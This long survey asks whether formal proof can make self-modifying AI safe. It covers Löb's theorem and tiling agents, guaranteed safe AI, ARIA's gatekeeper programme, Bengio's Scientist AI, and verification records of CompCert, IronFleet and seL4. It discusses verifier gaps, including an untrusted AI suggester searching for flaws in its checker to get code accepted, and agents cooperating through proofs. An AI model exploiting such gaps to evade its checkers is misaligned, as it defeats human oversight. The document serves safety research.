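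Another idea is to use an infinite series of equally strong theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, so that successors don't get weaker. Each theory has an axiom that whatever the next one proves is true. However, the series is inconsistent. Raising every index in a T0 proof by one turns it into a T1 proof, and T0 can prove that this works. T0 can therefore prove its own soundness, so by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

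Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to prevent this. In their version, theory n relies on theory n+1 only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets, which is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. T0 can check this condition for any particular n, so each agent can approve the next. But T0 cannot prove the condition for all n at once, because that would prove ZF consistent, so the trick of raising the numbers fails. Every agent in the series keeps at least the strength of T. The drawback is that T0 also proves that the condition fails for some n, so an agent using T0 would believe that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

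The second construction adds an unknown number k to the theory. If k is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves about k is true of k−1. So if k is positive and a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the agent can conclude that it is safe for at least k−1. The theory remains consistent if k is a million or a trillion, so outside observers can conclude that the system is safe for as many steps as they like. But nobody could explain what k would mean to the agent. Both constructions show that an agent can trust itself without its theory getting weaker with each successor, but nobody would want to give a real AI either set of beliefs.

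James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes a simpler approach to a toy problem. The program proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, rather than proving safety directly. The people who trust the theory then take the step from "provable" to "true". Payor warns that the method is brittle and notes that someone suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

Löb's theorem helps in some problems. FairBot is a program that plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. It can read its opponent's source code, and it cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists,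 both programs will find the proof they need and cooperate, which makes φ true. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Fallenstein published the result with five others, and Levine presents it as a theorem about when AI systems can cooperate. The argument works because finding the proof causes the cooperation. A successor can't be made safe in the same way, because proving that an action is good does not make it good.

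Real programs can search only for proofs up to some maximum length, but this does not generally exempt them from Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches with such a limit, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves it from a weaker assumption about how much longer a proof becomes when the theory has to verify it internally. The theorem implies that two copies of a program like FairBot cooperate whenever the limit is large enough. Levine lists how large it must be as an open problem, so nobody can yet say at what scale these effects would appear in a practical system.

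Yudkowsky compared the toy models with chess, arguing that a person who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has little hope of writing a program that plays well with limited power. A critic answered in the same discussion that there might be ten billion equally likely models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The number was only an illustration, but the critic had a point, because the chess analogy is a reason to solve the simple problem first only if a real AI will have a version of the same problem.

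### What probabilities change

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their own extension to probabilities "very crude" and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. Part of the difficulty is that a valid proof that an action is good stays valid whatever the successor learns later, whereas one more observation may reverse a conclusion based on strong evidence. Yudkowsky therefore thought that the separation of suggester and verifier would not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility.

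It was also unclear whether using probabilities removes the original obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the difficulties carried over directly to early probabilistic logics. But according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that agents that reason probabilistically trust their successors.

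A related 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a framework in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, but no computer could run it. Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold this work, since people predict their own behaviour without it. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its importance, but replied that nobody had a formal account of how an agent could conclude that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality, and people's ability to predict their own behaviour does not provide one.

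Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is closer to something a computer could do. Each day the system sets prices for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, as if they were shares, and each price serves as a probability. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The system is a logical inductor if no trader who computes reasonably fast and limits the possible losses can make unlimited profits from the prices. An agent could use such prices to estimate what another program will do before it has a proof, and revise the estimate as it computes more.

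Demski and colleagues think this framework has many of the properties that reasoning about oneself requires, but they describe two gaps. The early prices can be almost anything, because the system has not had time to think, so it is risky to base a lasting commitment on them. The system also has prices for only finitely many statements at any time. A statement listing all its current beliefs is much longer than any of these, so the system has no price for it and cannot plan for the case in which it holds those beliefs.

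Their own theorems use a different definition of trust, under which an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They apply this definition to updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Every plan that includes self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the environment rewards only behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. The proof is only a few lines long, but it reveals little about trust, because the agent has no later decisions left to trust.

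The other version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic and can go wrong. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and the second time doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 if it chooses green twice, $5 if it chooses red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one too. Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination failures don't happen. They also assume that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must know its own decision procedure, though not what the procedure will recommend. Under these and two other assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

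The authors call these results sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. One assumption requires the agent to know at least how good its future choice will be, which they compare to knowing the value of one's next chess move before knowing the move. The limit on self-modification also rules out the long series of rewrites that concerned Fallenstein. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited result for agents based on logical induction and sees room for better ones. But he can imagine researchers solving this whole area without learning much about when people should trust an AI.

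*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats full certification of a successor as impossible and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. That may be enough for a system that makes few changes, but small errors could add up over a series as long as Fallenstein's, and none of the probabilistic results can yet replace proof in that case.

### Program analysis and trust in later reasoning

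Steinhardt also suspected that Löb's theorem would be harmless in practice because he saw a parallel with Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Yet people prove useful facts about programs every day. A participant who worked on programming language theory objected that undecidability causes a great deal of trouble, and that researchers cope by designing languages and methods in which it cannot arise. Their approach still supports Steinhardt's practical advice to build programs that one can check.

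Fallenstein did not dispute that advice. She said that the work on Löb's theorem was not about getting around undecidability. The two problems are easy to confuse, and people still use undecidability to argue against provably safe AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for example, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. An agent can avoid that limit by declining whatever it cannot certify, but Löb's theorem can still stop it from approving even an exact copy of itself.

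She was concerned with the kind of fact that an AI would have to prove. Program analysis usually follows what a program does. For example, it can show that a loop ends because a counter falls by one on each pass and the loop stops when the counter reaches zero. In a series of a million AIs in which each designs the next, the first cannot follow the last one's steps. It has to argue that number 1,000,000 is safe because number 999,999 builds only safe AIs, which is true because of how number 999,998 built it, and so on. This is an argument about whether other systems reason correctly. Fallenstein thought Steinhardt was relying on the same kind of argument when he proposed that every change should come with a proof of safety, since the proposal is reassuring only to someone who believes that whatever has such a proof is safe. Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason that way.

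How often an AI needs this kind of argument depends on the property to be proved. Suppose the last instruction in a robot's program reduces any motor command above 5 to 5. The robot will never send a larger command, however badly the rest of the program reasons, and a proof of this need not mention the reasoning. The AI can approve a successor with the same last instruction, and Löb's theorem doesn't affect the proof. But no final instruction can guarantee good results in the world. Fallenstein asked how to verify that a distant descendant, with solar systems of computing material, would avoid running simulations that happen to contain suffering beings. Steinhardt's methods seem adequate for the robot, but nobody has shown how to extend them to Fallenstein's example.

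### Would a permanent checker avoid the problem?

Designers could let an AI replace everything except its proof checker. Every later version would have to act through the same checker, which accepts only proofs in a formal theory T, so the AI would never have to prove that T is sound. If the designers trust T, they have reason to trust whatever the checker approves, even when a much more intelligent suggester proposed it.

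This works well for properties that each change can preserve separately. In Amin's interpreter, for example, each proof shows only that the next change preserves earlier results. People can then conclude that a long series of such changes does too, without the interpreter having to reason about its own future proofs.

The obstacle returns if the checker has to approve actions by their eventual outcome. The agents that can continue, quit or explode get stuck even though they never modify themselves, because the value of continuing depends on what the next agent's proofs will lead it to do. An AI building a second AI on another computer faces the same difficulty. Giving the second AI a copy of the checker is not enough, since the first checker would have to prove that the actions the copy approves will be good.

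*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any fixed, sound proof checker also rejects infinitely many changes that would be improvements. In its simplest example, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A computer could list all the improvements that the checker accepts by going through every possible proof. But it cannot list all the real improvements, because some old programs score 0 only because they run forever, and no method identifies all programs that do. The checker must therefore miss some real improvements. The result does not show how many valuable changes engineers would lose.

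Nobody can repair a flaw in a permanent checker or give it stronger axioms. Amin's higher-level checker makes such changes possible, but it must itself be correct. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one participant imagined an AI with fixed methods of thinking and deciding and a changeable store of beliefs. This AI could not wreck itself by overwriting its methods, but the restriction might keep it from becoming very intelligent. Its goals would not be entirely safe either, because they would have meaning only in terms of beliefs that can change.

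Löb's theorem therefore limits logical components that approve a successor on the grounds that whatever the successor proves in the same theory will be true. It does not affect proofs that engineers complete before a program runs, or checkers that enforce a property one step at a time. It also does not show that a Friendly AI needs logical components, because it applies only to systems that already rely on proof. The designers of an AI that never proved anything would still need some other reason to trust the systems it builds.

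## Proposals to require a proof before an AI acts

Fallenstein wanted an AI that could prove things about its own successors. More recent proposals require less of the AI. It can be a learned system, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, and nobody has to understand its inner workings, because a separate component that people trust checks what it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common name and definition. The design resembles the suggester and verifier of Fallenstein and Soares, but the description of the environment is now a separate component, which engineers have to build and justify.

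### World model, specification and verifier

A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its environment. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to show that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and produce a certificate that others can check.

In the formal definition, a policy π is a rule that maps everything the AI has observed and done so far to its next action, or to probabilities over possible next actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would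 ideally have society choose that range by deliberation.

The world model returns a set of distributions because sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Engineers may know how often a robot's motor fails, but not how likely a child is to run in front of the robot. The model can list what the child might do, and the verifier has to show that the robot is safe in every case.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a billion steps, ε has to be as small as the risk Fallenstein allowed for each self-modification. The risk of an error in the world model can grow with every step, so a proof about an AI's effects on the world may lose much of the advantage of a proof about code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest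 approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass again or go into a safe mode. That makes each proof easier, but the risks of successive periods still add up.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models produced by machine learning, which people test or fully audit | Models proved to follow from physical laws, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
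| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logical formulas whose terms a neural network interprets | Comprehensive hand-written rules and, at the very top, everything that people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | Ordinary tests | Automated searches for failures, or estimates that would become exact with unlimited computing time | A known margin of error after a finite time, a proven bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that people can read |

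They argue that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The highest world-model level uses no world model, which makes sense for a property that does not depend on the environment, such as the robot's built-in limit on its motor commands.

### A request and its certificate

One proposed use is translating old C programs into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. For example, a C function might average two temperature readings, a and b, by computing (a + b)/2 and dropping any remainder. Its owner could ask a language model for a Rust version.

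1. The specification requires the Rust function to return the same number as the C function for every permitted input, without exceeding the range of a 32-bit integer.
2. The world model contains one fact about the sensors: readings are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000.
3. The language model proposes a/2 + b/2. The verifier tries a = 3 and b = 5, for which the C function returns 4 and the proposal returns 1 + 2 = 3, and rejects it.
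4. The language model proposes (a + b)/2, with a proof. Each reading is at most 1,000, so the sum is at most 2,000 and fits easily. Both languages therefore compute the same sum, and both drop the remainder.
5. The proof checker accepts the proof, and the owner installs the function with its certificate.

The owner does not have to trust the language model. But if someone later fits sensors that report values up to two billion, the sum can exceed the largest 32-bit integer, and the certificate no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over. Switching the system off is not always enough, because a moving car, for example, still needs a controller.

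Researchers have solved simple cases of translation, but in larger programs the two versions may be organised so differently that it is hard to define "the same behaviour".

### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made a stronger claim, that proof is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They propose running powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would run only code of this kind, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check a proof before each sensitive action. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, the design program, the chips it runs on, the synthesiser and the drones would each be a barrier.

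Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect neural networks to discover algorithms that other tools would then turn into ordinary code for deployment. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example. An automated tool extracted Python code from a network trained to add numbers, and his group proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. It is unclear how much of what neural networks learn can be turned into code this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, gives the example of a physicist who could program her method for steering a rocket but not her method for recognising her mother. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI may need to reach AGI before it can put all its knowledge into code, which could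 be too late.

They are more confident about finding proofs, partly because an AI can divide a proof into pieces. If finding each of two lemmas takes at most 2^20 attempts, finding both takes at most about two million, whereas an undivided search might take 2^40, or over a trillion. Checking the proof is easy in either case, and a checker for one widely used proof language takes only about 300 lines of Python.

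Their argument that proof is necessary starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This works for a closed digital system that the axioms describe completely, because one could in principle check every state, and the list of checks would be a proof. But the proof may be far too long to find or store. Even the number of possible states of a kilobyte of memory is 2,467 digits long.

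The argument is weaker for anything outside the computer. If a property has no proof, the theorem implies only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which need not be the real one. A bridge may be safe even though the axioms are too weak to rule out its collapse. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could be safe even if nobody has written down the proof, but they reply that people would then be relying on evidence that a clever adversary can fake. Their reply supports a claim about what people can know, much as the case against testing did, but it does not show that every unproved system is unsafe.

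Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, also argue that their approach is necessary, but they allow for others. One alternative is to extract a readable policy from a learned system and prove that policy safe directly, without a separate world model. They also recommend a portfolio that includes testing, and think that small successes, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, would be worthwhile even if the ambitious versions fail.

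### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. ARIA described its aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple published the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* in February 2024. One group of teams would build the language and tools for world models, specifications and certificates, a second would train AI to use the tools, and a third would apply the results to physical systems. A successful demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers.

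The second part never fully started. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he would more likely than not have selected no team for its main phase, because he now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It then dropped the planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper on one route to a powerful AI protects much less if anyone can use that AI through an ordinary chat interface.

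Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, became its director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and other systems quickly. It invited bids until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and from others that would attack them. It is due to end in late 2027. The programme belongs to a research area that Dalrymple (2023) had defined as Mathematics for Safe AI. In August 2026 ARIA moved this area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, but kept its remit and active funding the same.

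The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with companies on possible uses. The general toolkit was still unfinished in May 2026, when Ammann listed the modelling languages among the things the programme aimed to deliver.

ARIA gave up the demonstration that would have tested gatekeepers most directly, though not because anyone had shown that they cannot work. Its priority shifted from checking an AI's actions while it runs to using AI to prove properties of other software before that software runs. The new work may well show that logic is useful, but it will provide less evidence on whether a Friendly AI would contain a logical component.

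### The specification problem

Ammann expects that, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A proof covers only what somebody has written down, and nobody can yet write a formula for "this action harms no one" as they can for "the two functions return the same number".

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point. They use a causal model, a set of equations in which one can change an event and compute what would have followed. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility d, the level that is normal in the situation. An action x causes harm if

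u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′),

where o is the outcome of x, and o′ is the outcome that some other action x′ would have caused instead.

Suppose a medical AI prescribes drug A and the patient's outcome has a utility of 0.6, while drug B would have led to 0.9. The prescription was harmful if the default is 0.8, but if most people with the disease do badly and the default is therefore 0.5, it was harmless. Somebody has to choose the default, assign the utilities, and supply a model that correctly predicts what drug B would have done. The authors call this "to put it mildly, a challenge" for an AI whose actions affect millions of people over decades.

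Proving a simpler property instead may not prevent harm. For example, engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser's control software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but the synthesiser could still make a new pathogen, which would not be on the list. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances often stops doing so when a capable system searches for actions that satisfy it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

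There are several ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. An AI could learn people's preferences from data, but many different sets of preferences usually fit the same data, even an infinite amount of it. A formula could contain a neural network that recognises harm, but the proof would then show only that the network rarely labels the outcome as harmful. Designers could choose a cautious rule, such as one that gives the AI no incentive to influence the outside world, but a strict rule of this kind would also prevent the AI from doing much of what people want. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. For instance, nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a self-driving car does not hit anything.

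Dalrymple and colleagues also require specifications that the AI can satisfy completely. A specification could require "a risk of death below one in a million", for example, but not "as few deaths as possible", which would always give the AI a reason to do more.

They reply that other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do or optimise. This is partly true, but training can use thousands of human judgements about particular cases, while a proof needs a definition that covers all cases. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would keep to a formal version of "treat humans safely". He thought such a proof might be possible only for an imaginary AGI that needs an infeasible amount of computing power.

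### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Even a perfect definition of harm would need a world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that such models will not be available soon for the threats that matter most. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in its onboard software, but proved nothing about the physical landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

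He says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also require data on the body's initial state. In 2024 Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes, and people would still have to correct the map by hand.

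Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but doubts it will help enough with models and measurements before it becomes superintelligent. ARIA's 2025 decision does not contradict him, because the skills Dalrymple expected to arrive by default were mainly those needed to use the programme's tools. Hatfield-Dodds takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

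Omohundro replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that engineers already build bridges that last a century without simulating every atom, because they have design rules and know when the rules apply. One could write these rules in Lean and require a proof that each new design follows them. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a malicious designer could obey every rule and still build a bridge that collapses. Omohundro agreed that present rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said that designers should instead prove a system safe against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Designers would still have to specify that class correctly.

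The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. Omohundro saw the collapse as an argument for provable safety, but a critic asked how detailed the model of the ship would be. A model at the level of a circuit diagram would leave out power supply failures, and a model at the level of basic physics would be impossible to compute. Omohundro conceded that no proof can prevent physical failures, and said that the aim was to bound their probability and limit the damage. The probabilities would have to come from measurements, so the proof would be one part of a statistical guarantee.

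He also said critics were attacking claims he had not made, such as that formal methods would soon determine which DNA sequences are safe. He wanted proofs for more mundane things, including software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys. This aim is more defensible, but the 2023 paper did describe AI that would release a biochemical design only if it was provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise list a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and an AI that bounds the risk of any sequence it is given. Dickson's objection hardly affects the synthesiser but is a serious problem for the AI that bounds risk.

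A software engineer in the discussion distinguished properties of a program itself from properties that also depend on the rest of the world. One can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that its messages will not trigger an unknown bug in a database on somebody else's computer would require a description of that database and of everything else the program might reach.

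Dickson's objections therefore largely don't apply to code translation, access control and compliance with a fixed list, but they do apply to household robots, medical diagnosis and the climate, which Dalrymple and colleagues also propose as applications. Vehicles and power grids are in between, because engineers have good models of the machinery but poor models of the people around it. A self-improving AI would face both kinds of task. It would need to check whether a new version still contains the old checker, which is a question about code, and whether that version will be good for humanity, which depends on the world.

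Someone who receives a proof about a chatbot still cannot tell whether the program they are connected to is the one in the proof. Dickson thinks checking this would require continuous inspections, which AI companies may refuse. Ammann's plan includes research on the same problem, partly with cryptographic methods that let outsiders check a certificate without seeing private information.

### Scientist AI: an estimate instead of a proof

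Yoshua Bengio, another member of Dalrymple's group, has proposed a Scientist AI that would block an action if it estimated that the probability of harm was too high. It would still check each action beforehand, but would not require a proof that the action is safe. This suits cases where nobody can write a complete world model, because the system would learn many possible models and weigh them by the evidence.

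Dalrymple and colleagues, who refer to Bengio for the details, describe the method as approximate Bayesian inference. A neural network learns to estimate P(T | D), the probability of a theory T given the data D. Each theory can be a causal model that predicts what an action would do. The probability of harm is then the average over the theories, weighted by their probabilities:

P(harm) = sum over all T of P(T | D) × P(harm | T).

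Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and gives an action a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 1% and gives it a 50% chance. The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.5%, so a gate with a limit of 0.1% blocks the action even though the system estimates that it is almost certainly harmless. This caution about unlikely theories is the gate's main attraction. But if the network wrongly gives the second theory a probability of only 0.01%, the average falls to about 0.005% and the gate allows the action.

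The estimate should approach the correct value with more training, but people may not know how far off it is at any given moment. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows such estimates, but those without a known margin of error after a finite time fall below level 8, where Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees begin. A small bias also matters more over a long series of actions, as it did with Steinhardt's score for the current level of danger. The system also needs a definition of harm. It can be uncertain between several definitions, which is better than having to choose one, but the right one has to be among them.

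A Scientist AI can use ordinary logical deduction to work out what a theory implies about an action, especially if the theory is a readable program. However, a trained network estimates how likely the theory is to be true, and no proof checker verifies that estimate. Fallenstein's forecast was about machine-checked reasoning, so a successful Scientist AI would count against it unless the designers also proved a bound on the error of the network's estimates.

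## The record of formally verified software

The argument from long chains assumes that a correct proof removes nearly all the risk from the code it covers. Engineers have verified several substantial programs, and other researchers have spent years looking for faults in them, so we can compare this assumption with the record.

### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can make a correct program misbehave, and the programmer won't find the cause by rereading her own code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing compilers for the language C. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the number each printed at the end. If the numbers differed, at least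 one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote showed which.

This works only if every program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that make a program meaningless, such as letting a signed integer overflow, and another 52 where the compiler may choose between several options. Csmith had to avoid each of these or make sure it could not affect the printed number.

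The team reported more than 325 new bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source code and prepares it for the verified stages. One affected the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert treated it as false because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns a 32-bit −1 into 4,294,967,295. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert then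 produced instructions with numbers that were too large, and the assembler rejected them. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

But Csmith found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, where compilers rearrange a program to make it faster, although it found such errors in all the other compilers. Partly in response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing the development version without getting it to produce wrong code.

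If each test took one second, six years would be about 190 million tests. By the 3/N rule, that many tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about one in 60 million, and only for programs like those Csmith generates. Fallenstein's figure was one in 100 billion. The tests are consistent with a rate that low, but the reason to believe it is still the proof.

Testing also greatly improved the unverified compilers. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.6 produced wrong code about 2,500 times per million. Two versions later, after its developers had fixed many of the reported bugs, the rate was about two per million. Most programmers would be happy with that, but over a billion changes it would still mean about two thousand errors.

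The study also has some bearing on whether an AI could combine several fallible checks. Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, whereas Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs arise while the compiler works on its internal version of the program, which differs a lot between compilers. But their method would have missed an error that all the compilers shared.

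### Verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together as one service, for instance by keeping copies of the same data in case one computer fails. Messages between them can arrive late, twice or never, and any machine can crash, so even experienced programmers make mistakes in the protocols, the rules that keep the machines in agreement.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking there.

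| Where the fault was | CompCert | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code, violating a proved property | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 2 |
| Unverified code around the verified part | 6 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 |

The table leaves out CompCert's crashes and counts one borderline case among the 11. Verdi's leading server could run out of memory for nested function calls when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

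Most of the 11 faults were ordinary mistakes about networks and disks. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether the data contained them, so a client could hide a second command in the first. It also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between would lose data. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no faults of this kind.

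The two specification faults weakened what the proofs established, though they did not make the systems misbehave. IronFleet's server recognises a repeated request and does not carry it out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature. A programmer who relied on the proof could still easily have assumed that it covered more than it did.

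A worse tool fault was in IronFleet's build program, which ran the verifier but read only the first message of its output. If the underlying prover crashed, that message still reported no errors, so the build program accepted any code, even code with a plainly false assertion. The software package also included libraries that did not match the prover and made it crash.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that proof works where people apply it. But protocols accounted for only about 2% of the bugs in the unverified systems, while data storage and management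 tools accounted for 70%.

The study attributes the clean record of the verified parts to redundancy. A verified component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and the verifier has a flaw that happens to hide it. With honest programmers this coincidence is rare. An untrusted suggester that benefits from having its code accepted could search for a flaw and write code to exploit it, so the rate of accidental failures may greatly understate the risk in the design Fallenstein and Soares described. Fonseca and colleagues note in passing that the correctness of the tools matters even more when the programmer is an adversary.

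### seL4 and its assumptions

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. The proof shows that about 7,500 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. The developers reported that the proof, completed in 2009, was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each line of code, and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

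*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the work, as saying that the seL4 proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so that an attacker or an auditor has to look at the assumptions instead. He called this a big deal but not an absolute guarantee. Many people took the claim to be stronger. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project explained on its website why the proofs do not show that. Experts can also struggle to understand what a theorem means. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

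A second proof, which took 3.5 person-years, showed that seL4 can prevent information from passing between programs that are not supposed to communicate. A description of the result from November 2012 warned that the theorem could miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Anna Lyons found one within a month. The processor keeps a record of whether a program has reserved a memory location, and seL4 did not clear this record when it switched between programs, so one program could set it and the next could test it. The kernel never used the record, so the formal model of the hardware left it out. The theorem about the model was still true, and researchers later used a more detailed model of the processor to look for similar gaps.

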